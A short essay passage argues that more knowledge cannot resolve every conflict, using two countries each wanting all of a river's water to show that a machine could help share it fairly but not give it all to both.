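More knowledge also won't settle every dispute, because people want incompatible things. If two countries each want all the water in a river, a machine might help them waste less and share it more fairly, but it couldn't give all of it to both.
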